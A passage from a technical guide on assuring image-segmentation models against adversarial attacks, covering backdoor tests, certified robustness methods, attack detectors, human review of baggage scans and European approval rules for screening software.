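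To test the backdoor checks, one group can prepare 20 copies of the model and plant backdoors in ten of them, while another group tries to identify those copies without knowing how many there are. If the second group finds seven of the ten and wrongly flags one clean copy, the operator knows that the checks miss some backdoors even under favourable conditions. The groups should use several kinds of trigger, because a search that reliably finds printed symbols may never find a trigger that depends on the arrangement of ordinary objects.

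## Mathematical guarantees for masks

A certificate is a proof that no change to the image within a stated bound can alter a pixel's label. The size of that bound is called the certified radius. When an attack fails, a different one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for all changes within the bound, including those nobody has thought of, but not for changes outside it.

The most direct kind of proof traces every permitted change through the network's layers, but it works only for small models. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that even leading verification competitions have used only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. The version of SAM in the fine-tuning study had 93.7 million.

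### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can handle large models because it needs only their outputs. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted it from image classifiers. For each image, the software takes five steps:

1. Add random noise to every brightness value and run the model. Do this 10 times and note each pixel's most common label.
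2. Make 100 fresh noisy copies and count how often each pixel receives that label.
3. Test whether the label's true share of the votes is above a threshold τ, such as 75%.
4. Correct for having tested about two million pixels at once.
5. Keep the labels that pass and abstain on the other pixels.

Abstaining makes the method practical, because otherwise one unstable pixel on the edge of a car could prevent the software from certifying anything in the image.

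The correction in step 4 makes the test much stricter. Fischer and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying even one pixel in the image. For a single pixel, 89 matching votes out of 100 would be enough to show that the true share is above 75%. The simplest correction divides the 0.1% by the number of pixels, so in an image of 2,097,152 pixels, each pixel needs 98 matching votes. Fischer and colleagues mainly use a less strict method, the Holm correction, which starts with the pixels that have the most matching votes and relaxes the requirement slightly after each one that passes.

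The certified radius is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674, because 75% of the distribution lies below that value. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17.

The formula works because a small change to the image can shift the votes by only a limited amount. If a label has a share p of the votes, a change of size d cannot reduce that share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). For p = 0.75 and d = 0.1, the lowest possible share is 61%, so the label still wins. At d = 0.17 the lowest possible share is 50%, and the label is no longer guaranteed to win.

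The proof shows which label wins, but not by how much. A change within the radius could lower the winning label's share from 76% to 51%, and the software would then abstain. Fischer and colleagues word their theorem as if this couldn't happen, but their argument supports only the weaker claim that the same label still wins. An attacker may therefore be able to make holes in a mask even where swapping labels is impossible.

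### How small a radius of 0.17 is

The radius is a Euclidean norm. To calculate it, square the change to each brightness value, add up the squares and take the square root. A colour image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels has 6,291,456 values. If an attacker changes every one by 8/255, the norm is:

8/255 × √6,291,456 ≈ 79

This is about 470 times the certified radius. A radius of 0.17 covers a change of one brightness level in all three colours of about 600 of the two million pixels.

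More noise can't close the gap, because certifying a norm of 79 with the same threshold would require a σ of about 117, or 117 times the full range from black to white. Raising the threshold to 95% would reduce the required σ only to 48.

A vendor can truthfully call a model certified at a radius of 0.17, but the buyer can't tell from the certificate how the model would do against an attack of 8/255. The model might withstand the attack, since the certified radius is only a lower bound on its robustness, so the buyer still needs the white-box test.

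The buyer should also check that the product takes the majority vote over many noisy copies of each image. The proof applies only to the label that wins this vote, so a product that runs the network once per image to save time has no certificate. Even with the vote, the proof shows only that a label is stable, so smoothing can certify "road" where the model confidently mislabels a pedestrian as road.

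### Accuracy, abstention and run time

On 100 Cityscapes images, Fischer and colleagues' method gave a correct, certified label to 88% of pixels at a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 11%. It took 93 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.3 km. Certified mIoU was 59%, compared with 81% for an ordinary model without a certificate. On Pascal Context, a more varied set of photographs with 59 classes, certified accuracy was 55% and the method abstained on 22% of pixels.

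Noise destroys detail, so a larger radius usually lowers accuracy. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, tried to recover the detail by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, before segmenting it. They used a public diffusion model and segmentation models that had never been trained on noisy images.

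The table compares the methods on Cityscapes. It also includes a faster method from 2025, described below.

| Method | Radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Certified mIoU | Abstention | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | none | none (97% uncertified) | none (81% uncertified) | none | 0.5 s |
| Smoothing, full-size images | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 s |
| Smoothing, full-size images | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 s |
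| Smoothing, images shrunk to half size for the model | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 s |
| Diffusion, then a transformer | 0.17 | 77% | 41% | 24% | 131 s with a smaller segmentation model |
| Diffusion, then a transformer | 0.34 | 65% | 28% | 36% | as above |
| Lipschitz network (2025) | 0.17 | 77% | not compared | none | 0.1 s |

On Cityscapes, Fischer and colleagues reached 86% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.34 by shrinking each noisy image before segmenting it, which takes little computation and averages away much of the noise. The later diffusion method from Laousy and colleagues did worse at that radius, although it looks like a large improvement in their own comparison, which used smoothing on full-size images. On Pascal Context, the diffusion method did better at the same radius, with 54% certified accuracy against 36%, but it also used a stronger segmentation model.

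A low abstention rate can be misleading. At a radius of 0.67, plain smoothing on full-size images abstained on 31% of pixels and the diffusion method on 53%. But plain smoothing labelled only 6% of pixels correctly, while the diffusion method labelled 47% correctly. Laousy and colleagues observed that plain smoothing gave large areas the wrong class.

### Falling back to a coarser label

Many abstentions happen because the votes are split between similar classes. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, certify a broader label in these cases. Their method uses the first set of noisy copies to find pixels where the top two classes are close, assigns those pixels a coarser level in a fixed hierarchy, then counts fresh votes at that level.

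Suppose a pixel gets 60 votes for car, 38 for truck and 2 for road. No single class has the 98 votes needed for certification, so plain smoothing abstains. The broader label "vehicle" covers both car and truck and has 98 votes, so the software can certify it. The software must choose how broad a label to use before it counts the final votes, because choosing afterwards would invalidate the statistical test.

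The method reduced abstention from 7.3% to 5.2% on Cityscapes and from 21.8% to 16.4% on ACDC, a set of street scenes in adverse conditions. To avoid rewarding vague labels, Anani and colleagues gave coarser labels a lower score. With 19 classes, a correct "human" label, which covers pedestrians and riders, scores 0.76 instead of 1. The average score on Cityscapes rose only from 0.89 to 0.90. The method still runs the model on at least 100 noisy copies, so it should take about as long as plain smoothing.

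The label hierarchy has to group classes that call for the same decision. The label "human" is enough for a car to brake, even if it doesn't specify whether the person is on a bicycle. In a baggage scanner, a certified label of "metal object" could cover both a knife and a belt buckle, so it wouldn't be enough to decide whether to raise an alarm.

Abstention was also concentrated at the edges of objects. On Cityscapes, plain smoothing abstained on 19% of boundary pixels and 5% of the rest, and the hierarchy reduced these to 14% and 4%. A distant pedestrian is only a few pixels wide, so much of the mask is boundary. Certified accuracy over the whole image could therefore be high even when many small pedestrians have no useful certificate. The vendor should report the share of dangerous objects that have enough certified pixels to trigger the alarm or the brakes.

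### Faster certificates from 2025

Massena and colleagues avoid the noisy copies by building the guarantee into the network. They constrain each layer so that the network is L-Lipschitz, meaning its scores can't change by more than L times the change to the image. If the top class at a pixel leads the next by a margin m, the pixel's certified radius is m / (√2 × L). With L = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the radius is 0.14.

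An attacker who wants to change many labels has to divide one budget among them. The network's guarantee implies that the squared radii of the changed pixels add up to at most the square of the budget. If each pixel has a radius of 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 0.17 can change at most 0.17² / 0.01² = 289 of them. To find the worst case for a whole image, the software sorts the pixels by radius and assumes that the attacker changes those with the smallest radii first.

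The method needs only one run of the network, and its result doesn't depend on chance. On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it certified 77% of pixels at a radius of 0.17 in about 0.1 seconds. When Massena and colleagues ran smoothing on an ordinary network, it certified 85% but took 63 seconds. The car travels about 1.4 metres during the faster calculation, so calculation time no longer rules out a certificate for a vehicle, though the size of the radius still might.

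The method can also bound the share of pixels an attacker can make the network miss. For polyps in endoscopy images, it guaranteed that attacks with a norm of up to 0.1 would make the network miss no more than 61% of the polyp's pixels on average. At 0.3, the limit was 87%. Even the guarantee at 0.1, which means finding at least 39% of a polyp's pixels on average, is hardly enough for a hospital to approve a system. The real damage may be much smaller than these limits. In tests on photographs of pets, attacks did less harm than the bound allowed, and the gap widened as the allowed norm grew.

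Standard attention layers don't have this Lipschitz property, so the method can't simply be applied to SAM or other transformers.

A second 2025 method works with any architecture but offers a weaker guarantee. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) choose a family of changes, such as darkening some of the bright pixels, and draw thousands of examples at random. They use the model's outputs to calculate a range for every class score at every pixel. A pixel's label is settled if one class's range lies entirely above the others. Otherwise, the pixel counts as unknown. With 8,000 draws for the final calculation, they have 99.7% confidence that the ranges hold for at least 99.9% of further changes drawn the same way. Average run times were 5.6 minutes for chest X-rays and 18.3 minutes for street scenes.

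This guarantee is closer to the 300 clean trials than to a proof against an attacker, who would look for the remaining 0.1% of changes. It is better suited to accidental faults, provided that the random changes resemble the changes those faults cause.

### Certificates against patches

A certificate against patches assumes a limit on how much of the image an attacker can cover, but not on how much they can change the pixels there. This is much closer to what an attacker could do with a poster beside a road. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) proposed the first such certificate, for image classifiers, after finding that simple white-box attacks broke most existing defences.

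*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to segmentation. The software hides part of the image, fills the gap with a model's guess at what was there, and segments the result. It repeats this with different parts hidden and compares the labels.

To detect a patch, the software makes several versions of the image, each with a different vertical strip hidden. The strips overlap enough that any patch of the permitted size fits entirely within at least one of them. The version with the patch hidden is the same whether or not the attacker added the patch. If a patch changes a label that was the same in every version before the attack, that version keeps the old label, and the mismatch triggers an alert.

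To recover the right label, the software makes at least five versions of the image, each showing a different set of narrow strips. A patch can touch the visible strips in at most two versions. If a pixel would have the same label in all five versions without the patch, it keeps that label in at least three, so the majority vote does not change.

The table gives results on the ADE20K photographs for the strongest segmentation model that Yatsura and colleagues tried. Large classes, such as road and sky, fill more than 20% of an image on average when they appear.

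| | Detection, patch up to 1% of the image | Recovery, patch up to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified and correct | 64% | 46% |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57% | 41% |
| Certified recall, average of all classes | 33% | 13% |
| mIoU without a patch (53% undefended) | 53% | 25% |
| False alerts among correctly labelled pixels | 20% | not applicable |
| Time per image on five GPUs | about 4 s | about 2 s |

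Recovery cuts the model's ordinary mIoU by more than half, which is too much for most safety uses. Detection leaves the masks unchanged, but it raises alerts on a fifth of correctly labelled pixels even without an attack. It would need a rule for deciding which alerts matter, and an attacker could still deliberately trigger more.

The low recall for small classes has no complete remedy, because a patch can cover a small object entirely. Yatsura and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't outline an object they can't see.

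The size limit fits the vehicle specification well. With the 90-degree camera used earlier, a square item 60 cm across covers less than 1% of the image until the car is about 4 metres away. But the guarantee assumes a single patch, so it wouldn't apply to a street with two hostile posters.

### Changes outside the bound

Each certificate covers only the permitted changes to one particular image. Adding an object usually changes the image by far more than a radius of 0.17 allows. If a knife covers 2,000 pixels and changes their values by 0.3 on average, the norm of the change is at least 0.3 × √6,000, or about 23. The certificate doesn't establish whether the model will recognise the knife, or whether it still would if a smuggler turned it on its edge.

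Ordinary lighting changes also fall outside the bound. Brightening the whole image by one level out of 255 has a norm of about 9.8, or 58 times the radius. Fischer and colleagues explain that smoothing can use random changes other than noise, and they certified a model of 3D shapes against rotation this way. A developer could do something similar for brightness, but the certificate wouldn't cover rain, glare or a dirty lens. The higher abstention rate on ACDC suggests that certificates cover fewer pixels in bad conditions.

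The proof applies to the trained model whether or not its training data was poisoned. In the earlier example, a backdoor makes the model label pedestrians as road when a symbol is in view. The votes may agree on "road" for an image with the symbol and on "pedestrian" for the same image without it, and smoothing will certify each label. Both certificates can be valid, because adding the symbol changes the image more than either certificate covers.

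### When a certificate is worth its cost

Noise-based certificates make most sense where an attacker can make small edits to an image file and the result isn't needed immediately. An online service that accepts uploads, or an archive of satellite images, might be able to spend 90 seconds on an important image. The operator should first check that the certified radius includes the changes an attacker would plausibly make, which a radius of 0.17 often won't.

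Certified patch detection is worth trying where the specification limits the size of a physical object and the software has a few seconds to respond. A slow inspection robot might meet both conditions, but a car at 50 km/h would need a much faster version of the method.

For a cabin-baggage scanner, the main threat is a rearranged bag, which changes far more of the image than these radii cover. Unless the airport also doubts the data link, it would learn more by spending the money on another round of tests with rebuilt bags.

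## Checks during operation and human review

After a model is released, a wrong mask does no harm if a check catches it before a car fails to brake or a dangerous bag reaches an aircraft. Software can monitor the model's output for signs of error, the mask can be compared with data from a second sensor, or a person can look at the image. To judge a check, an operator needs to know its inputs, its rule for raising an alarm, and how often it misses attacks and raises false alarms.

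Studies of attack detectors often report the share of attacks caught when the detector also flags 5% of clean images. At that rate, a car camera running at 30 frames a second would produce about 5,400 false alarms an hour. If one image in 10,000 came from an attacker and the detector caught every one, there would still be about 500 false alarms for each attacked image. A practical system would need a much stricter threshold, or a rule that raises an alarm only when several frames are flagged, and either could lower the share of attacks caught.

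### Uncertainty in the model's output

A model under attack often spreads its probabilities over several classes. Entropy measures this spread:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C) / log C

Dividing a pixel's entropy by log C, where C is the number of classes, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. With 19 classes, a pixel with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 for two of them has a normalized entropy of 0.03. A pixel with 0.45 for road, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.15 for a third class has a normalized entropy of 0.34.

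*Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2024) presents a detector built from uncertainty measures. For each image, the detector takes the average entropy, two similar measures, and the average probability of each class, for a total of 22 numbers in a street model with 19 classes. A simple classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the image is clean and raises an alarm if that probability is too low. Maag and Fischer trained one version on clean images and images from a single mild attack, then tested it on other attacks.

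The detector's accuracy reached 100% in some tests and 96.9% against an attack that deletes pedestrians. The second figure is surprising, because the detector averages entropy over the whole image. If entropy rises by 0.3 at each of a pedestrian's 2,000 pixels in a two-million-pixel image, the average rises by only 0.0003. But about 15% of all pixels had wrong labels after the attack, compared with 7% on clean images, so errors elsewhere in the scene may have made the attack detectable. An attack that didn't affect the rest of the scene might be harder to detect.

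A follow-up paper, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024), covered more attacks and five models, and average accuracy was 89.4%. This average uses the threshold that gave the best accuracy in each test, but an operator has to fix the threshold in advance and would probably get lower accuracy. The detector was less accurate on transformers and against a strong attack that made the model label large areas wrongly but confidently.

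Both studies assume that the attacker doesn't know about or target the detector. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier detector for small photographs that caught 96% of attacks with 1% false alarms. Other researchers then designed an attack to evade it, which succeeded 98% of the time but needed noticeably larger changes to the image. Ledda and colleagues also attacked a segmentation model to lower its uncertainty. In their two example images, pushing every pixel towards "background" made the model more confident almost everywhere, which would suit an attacker who wants it to miss an object.

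### Objects outside the model's list

A street-scene model with 19 classes must assign one of them to each pixel of a sofa on the road. Methods for segmenting unfamiliar objects give every pixel an anomaly score and mark the pixels above a threshold. The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability. Other methods train the model on street scenes with foreign objects pasted in, or rebuild the scene from the predicted mask and look for differences from the original image.

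Two well-known benchmarks, *Fishyscapes* (2019) and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), report the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly marks as anomalous when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the anomalous ones. Even a 1% rate means about 20,000 wrongly marked pixels in an image of two million, ten times the area of a 2,000-pixel obstacle. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* also scores whole objects, which is closer to what a braking system needs.

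Attackers can target anomaly scores too. *PatchGuard* (2025) adapted SegPGD and SEA, the segmentation attacks described earlier, to test an anomaly detector. A vehicle team should test its own detector the same way, using a loss that lowers the obstacle's anomaly score.

### Agreement between views, models and sensors

Another check segments overlapping parts of an image separately and compares the results. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, chose random pairs of overlapping crops and measured how well the two sets of labels agreed in the overlap. They flagged an image if its average agreement was lower than on clean images. The check's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, was close to 100% with five or more pairs.

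In a further test, the attack targeted the whole image and a random set of crops together, and the AUC stayed close to 100%. A simpler check, comparing the labels before and after blurring the image, had looked just as good against ordinary attacks. But when the attacker knew about the blurring, its AUC fell to 0% in some settings, meaning every attacked image looked less suspicious than every clean one.

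The crop result is encouraging, but the attacks replaced the entire mask with something unrelated, such as a cartoon cat. An attack that erases one pedestrian would affect only the crops near that person, so the average over all crops might barely change. The check is also slow because 50 pairs require 100 extra runs of the model.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to detect attacked images using a network that estimates distance as well as labels. The outline of a parked car, for example, should appear in the photograph, the distance map and the mask. The software compares the edges in each pair and raises an alarm if two of the three comparisons fall below their thresholds. It detected up to 100% of attacked images, depending on the strength of the attack, with 5% false alarms.

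Klingner and colleagues also designed an attack that corrupts both outputs while keeping their edges aligned. The check uses the final labels, which provide no usable gradient, so the attack used the class probabilities instead. This substitution may have misdirected the attack's search, so a stronger test would add an attack that needs no gradients.

Both outputs come from one camera and largely from one network, so they can fail together. Two separate models can also share a weakness, especially if they have the same backbone, as the transfer attacks showed. A lidar is more independent because it measures distances with laser pulses, and a printed pattern on a nearby wall doesn't affect the pulses that reach the pedestrian. If the lidar records a cluster of points above the road where the mask contains only road, the software can raise an alarm.

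Even this independence has limits, since heavy rain degrades both sensors and poor alignment between them causes false alarms. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed solid objects whose shape made detection systems using both camera and LiDAR miss them. The radar in the vehicle specification therefore needs its own attack test before the operator relies on its 99% success rate.

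### Consistency over time

A pedestrian can't vanish between two video frames a thirtieth of a second apart, so a sudden change in a model's output may indicate an attack. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) estimates how the scene is moving, predicts the current frame from earlier ones, and compares the model's output on the predicted and real frames. The method detected more than 95% of attacked frames across several tasks, including segmentation, and the rate hardly changed when the attacker had access to the detector. Detection took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5.6 metres in 0.4 seconds.

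A version that needs less computation compares the outputs directly. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) measured the squared difference between an object detector's outputs half a second apart. The difference averaged 25.5 for two clean frames, with a standard deviation of 6.2, and 46.9 when one of the frames contained a patch, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If both follow a normal distribution, an alarm threshold of 36 would give about 4.5% false alarms and miss 1% of patches. Raising the threshold to 40 would cut false alarms to 1% but miss 7% of patches.

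These checks look for sudden changes, so they can miss a mask that is wrong in the same way in every frame. A poster may already be affecting the model when the pedestrian first comes into view, leaving no correct mask for comparison. Giving the model a correct mask at regular intervals may not help either. In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026), the attack remained effective on SAM 3 and SAM 2.1 despite such corrections.

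### Thresholds for a chosen error rate

Conformal methods don't detect attacks. They choose a score threshold that keeps the average error below a level set by the operator. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) defines the error as the share of an object's true pixels that the mask leaves out. For a limit α, the basic procedure has three steps:

1. Collect n labelled images that the model didn't see in training.
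2. For each possible threshold, calculate R, the average share of object pixels missed.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which (n × R + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than α.

With 999 images and a limit of 5%, R can be at most 4.9%. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) explains that the procedure needs at least 1/α − 1 images for a limit of α, which is 19 images for 5% and 199 for 0.5%. The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of calibration images, so it is weaker than the 95% confidence from 598 clean trials.

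A model can meet a limit on missed pixels and still miss whole tumours, so the operator may prefer to calibrate on whole objects, using the specification's definition of a miss. Splitting the objects into groups also helps. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) groups masks by properties such as volume and controls the average risk across the groups, though that average could still be acceptable when the risk in one group is high.

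Lowering the miss rate usually produces more false positives. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) fine-tuned a polyp model to account for the final threshold and cut its false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average at the chosen miss rates. If false positives matter more, the operator can control those instead. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this by shrinking the mask or raising the score threshold, and *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) applies a similar limit to defect detection.

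All these guarantees require the calibration images and future images to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. New trays or a snowy week can break this assumption. An attacker breaks it deliberately, so the guarantee behind a conformal threshold does not count in a test under attack.

### How much credit a monitor earns

The table shows which detectors researchers tested against an attacker who knew about them.

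| Check | Result against ordinary attacks | Result against an attacker who knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (Maag and colleagues) | 89% average accuracy at the best threshold | No test; the study assumes secrecy |
| Overlapping crops (Xiao and colleagues) | AUC near 100% | AUC near 100% |
| Blurred copy (Xiao and colleagues) | AUC near 100% | AUC down to 0% in some settings |
| Edges of image, distance map and mask (Klingner and colleagues) | Up to 100% detection at 5% false alarms | Tested, but with a substitute for the real check |
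| Motion between frames (*AdvIT*) | Above 95% detection | Almost unchanged |

Relying on an untested monitor can make the pass mark far too lenient. In the airport example, the operator tolerates one missed weapon a year out of 200. If a monitor catches 95% of the scanner's misses, the scanner can miss up to 10% of weapons. If an attacker can evade the monitor 98% of the time, as happened with the early uncertainty detector, the limit is about 0.5%, almost the same as with no monitor. An operator who accepted the vendor's 95% figure would then set the limit about 20 times too high.

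Some papers don't report even the basic rates. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) show how much an attack damages segmentation, but give no detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate. Although they acknowledge that attackers can bypass many detectors by adapting to them, they don't test an attack designed to evade their own detector.

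Tests of two detectors for other vision tasks show how to run the missing test. *SpaNN* (2025) adds a term for avoiding detection to the attacker's loss and varies its weight. As the patches became harder to detect, their effect on the model fell faster than the detection rate. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses four attacks that each try to fool the classifier and the detector together.

Most of these detectors look for altered pixels, but a scan of a rearranged bag has none. A baggage team should therefore test its monitor on the arrangements that defeated the scanner.

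### The arithmetic of human review

In an invented example, an algorithm misses 5% of weapons, and officers miss 20% of the weapons in the images they view. Officers never dismiss a correct alarm, and their errors are independent of the algorithm's. If officers view every image, a weapon gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of the time. If they view only the images that trigger an alarm, 5% get through. If an attack raises the algorithm's miss rate to 60% without affecting the officers, these figures rise to 12% and 60%.

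| | Ordinary bags | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Officers view every image, independent errors | 1% | 12% |
| Officers view every image, but miss half of what the algorithm misses | 2.5% | 30% |
| Alarm-only viewing | 5% | 60% |

Officers sometimes dismiss correct alarms. If they dismissed 2% of them, ordinary misses would rise to 2.9% with full review and 6.9% with alarm-only viewing.

The second row of the table does not assume that officers and software make errors independently, since both may do worse on the same cluttered bags. An attack on the image file could instead make their errors overlap less, because a faint pattern that causes the model to miss a knife may leave the knife clearly visible to an officer.

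The software's output can also influence the officer through automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

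These figures come from classifying mammograms and don't transfer directly to searching suitcases. But an officer who sees no highlighted object may well look less carefully. Operators should therefore measure how often reviewers miss objects when the software is running and has been deliberately made to give wrong results. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's marks would reduce the bias, but it takes longer.

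### The case for alarm-only viewing

People often miss things that rarely appear. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for tools among other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

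Far fewer than 1% of real bags contain a weapon. Suppose the airport with 200 weapons a year screens two million bags, so one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon. If the software flags 10% of the bags and catches 95% of the weapons, about one flagged bag in 1,050 contains a weapon. If officers review only the flagged images, weapons are almost ten times as common among the images they see. Officers can also spend a minute on each flagged image in the time it would take to spend six seconds on every image. This should reduce fatigue and speed up the queue.

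Alarm-only viewing can therefore be safer than the older practice of officers working without software. In the invented example, officers alone miss 20% of weapons, and alarm-only viewing misses 5% when nobody uses the attack. If a share s of weapons comes from people using the attack, alarm-only viewing misses 5% + 55% × s, which stays below 20% until s reaches about 27%. Most travellers who bring weapons do so by mistake, so alarm-only viewing could let through fewer weapons overall. But it would let through more of the weapons carried by people who had planned to beat the scanner, which are the most likely to harm someone.

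The choice depends mainly on how the scanner performs under attack. If it meets its 5% limit under those conditions, the case for alarm-only viewing is strong. An airport that knows only the scanner's ordinary accuracy can't tell whether the check it removed was redundant or the only one that would have stopped a determined smuggler.

### Random checks and planted weapons

Airports can have officers view a random sample of the images that raise no alarm. If officers view 10% of these images and find 80% of the weapons in that sample, they catch 8% of the weapons the software misses. This barely improves the overall miss rate, but it makes repeated attempts risky for the attackers. If a group gets 28 bags containing weapons past the software, there is about a 90% chance that officers find at least one.

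Random checks are a poor way to measure the miss rate because missed weapons are rare. In the airport example, the software misses ten weapons a year. A 10% sample would include about one of them, and officers might overlook it.

Testers get the missing evidence from covert tests, in which they send bags with planted weapons through the normal lanes without warning staff. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried banned items through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including physical searches, so the failure rate doesn't measure image review alone.

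Many airports also insert artificial threats into the images that officers view, which keeps officers alert and measures their performance. However, if the system adds the threat after the algorithm has analysed the scan, the test does not measure the algorithm's performance. An airport with alarm-only viewing needs to test with physical items in real bags, packed by different people and changed often enough that neither staff nor developers learn to recognise them.

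### Fallbacks, logs and withdrawal

An alarm from a monitor helps only if there is a safer action to take. A car can slow down and rely more on radar. At 30 km/h it needs about 9 metres to process the image and stop, compared with 21 metres at 50 km/h, so it can still stop in time if the model identifies a pedestrian later, when they are closer and appear larger in the image. Stopping suddenly in a fast lane, however, could be more dangerous than continuing. In radiotherapy, a clinician can discard the software's outline and draw a new one.

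The fallback shouldn't depend on the faulty mask, and it must handle the workload. If an airport goes back to having officers view every image, it needs enough officers who still have the skill, and they need regular practice to keep it. The team should also test whether an attacker can trigger the fallback on purpose, for instance to overwhelm staff with images.

A log should record the model version, scores, mask, monitor readings and reviewer's decision for each image, and keep the original sensor data for at least a random sample. The log has to include images that raised no alarm, because the errors that the monitors missed are among them. The team can then check whether a newly discovered attack worked in the past. Privacy rules may limit how long the operator can keep the images.

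The operator should agree on the triggers for withdrawal before release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the lanes open. The table gives invented examples for the cabin-baggage scanner.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Two misses among a month's 50 planted weapons | Officers view every image until the team finds the cause |
| The software misses the same arrangement in three of five rebuilt bags | Officers view every image, and the vendor receives the case in confidence |
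| The model file doesn't match its approved hash | Staff switch the software off |
| The weights leak, or a new attack works on a copy | Officers view every image while the team repeats the tests |
| The share of bags flagged changes sharply without an explanation | The team investigates that day |

If the true miss rate were 0.5%, the first trigger would occur by chance in about 2.6% of months, or roughly once every three years. If the miss rate rose to 10%, it would occur within a month 97% of the time. The first trigger can't detect a secret arrangement that the testers never plant, and a few smugglers using such an arrangement wouldn't noticeably change the share of bags flagged.

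The person who runs the lanes needs the authority to withdraw the model without the vendor's consent. Returning to the previous version is safe only if that version finds the weapon the new one missed. The team should check this with the logged scans before reinstalling the old model.

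## Approval rules and the assurance case

An airport can't use a scanner until a public authority has approved it, however good the airport's own test results are. In Europe, approval rests largely on laboratory tests whose pass marks are secret. The public description of those tests doesn't include having people act as smugglers to find weaknesses. Approval doesn't settle whether officers at a particular airport can safely stop viewing every image, so the airport has to make that case itself.

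### The European laboratory test

ECAC, the European Civil Aviation Conference, runs a testing programme called the Common Evaluation Process (CEP). It began in 2009, when national laboratories were testing scanners in different ways and some states had no laboratory. Peral Pecharromán (2014), in *ECAC Common Evaluation Process of Security Equipment*, sets out the steps:

1. The manufacturer asks ECAC for a test.
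2. A management group assigns the equipment to a national test centre.
3. The centre tests it by a common method.
4. The management group reviews the centre's report.
5. If the equipment meets the standard, ECAC sends a report to its member states and adds the equipment to a public list. If it doesn't, the manufacturer gets a debriefing and a closing letter.

The states also agreed on a common list of threats, which makes results from different laboratories comparable. However, a smuggler can keep trying methods that aren't on the list until one works.

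The public lists name only equipment that passed, so they don't show how many attempts a product needed. Suppose a product that falls short of the standard has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer submits three versions of equal quality, there is a 49% chance that at least one passes. ECAC may have rules against this, but its public description gives none.

ECAC states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification and leaves both to national authorities, although SeeTrue and other vendors call a pass "ECAC certification". In the EU, however, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/111* (2020) makes equipment that passes automatically eligible for an "EU Stamp", which allows its use in every member state. Airports may install the equipment while the final decision is pending. In 2023 the European Commission extended this scheme to software that detects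 prohibited items.

National approval can come before the laboratory test. Member states may run their own approval schemes, and the Dutch authorities approved both SeeTrue's and Smiths Detection's software before ECAC listed either. Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* reports that Germany's interior ministry set the requirements for the software at Frankfurt. The airport was using it by January 2026, about three months before ECAC listed Smiths Detection's software. An airport that cites an approval should therefore specify which authority gave it and which software version it covers.

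### Updates in the 2026 lists

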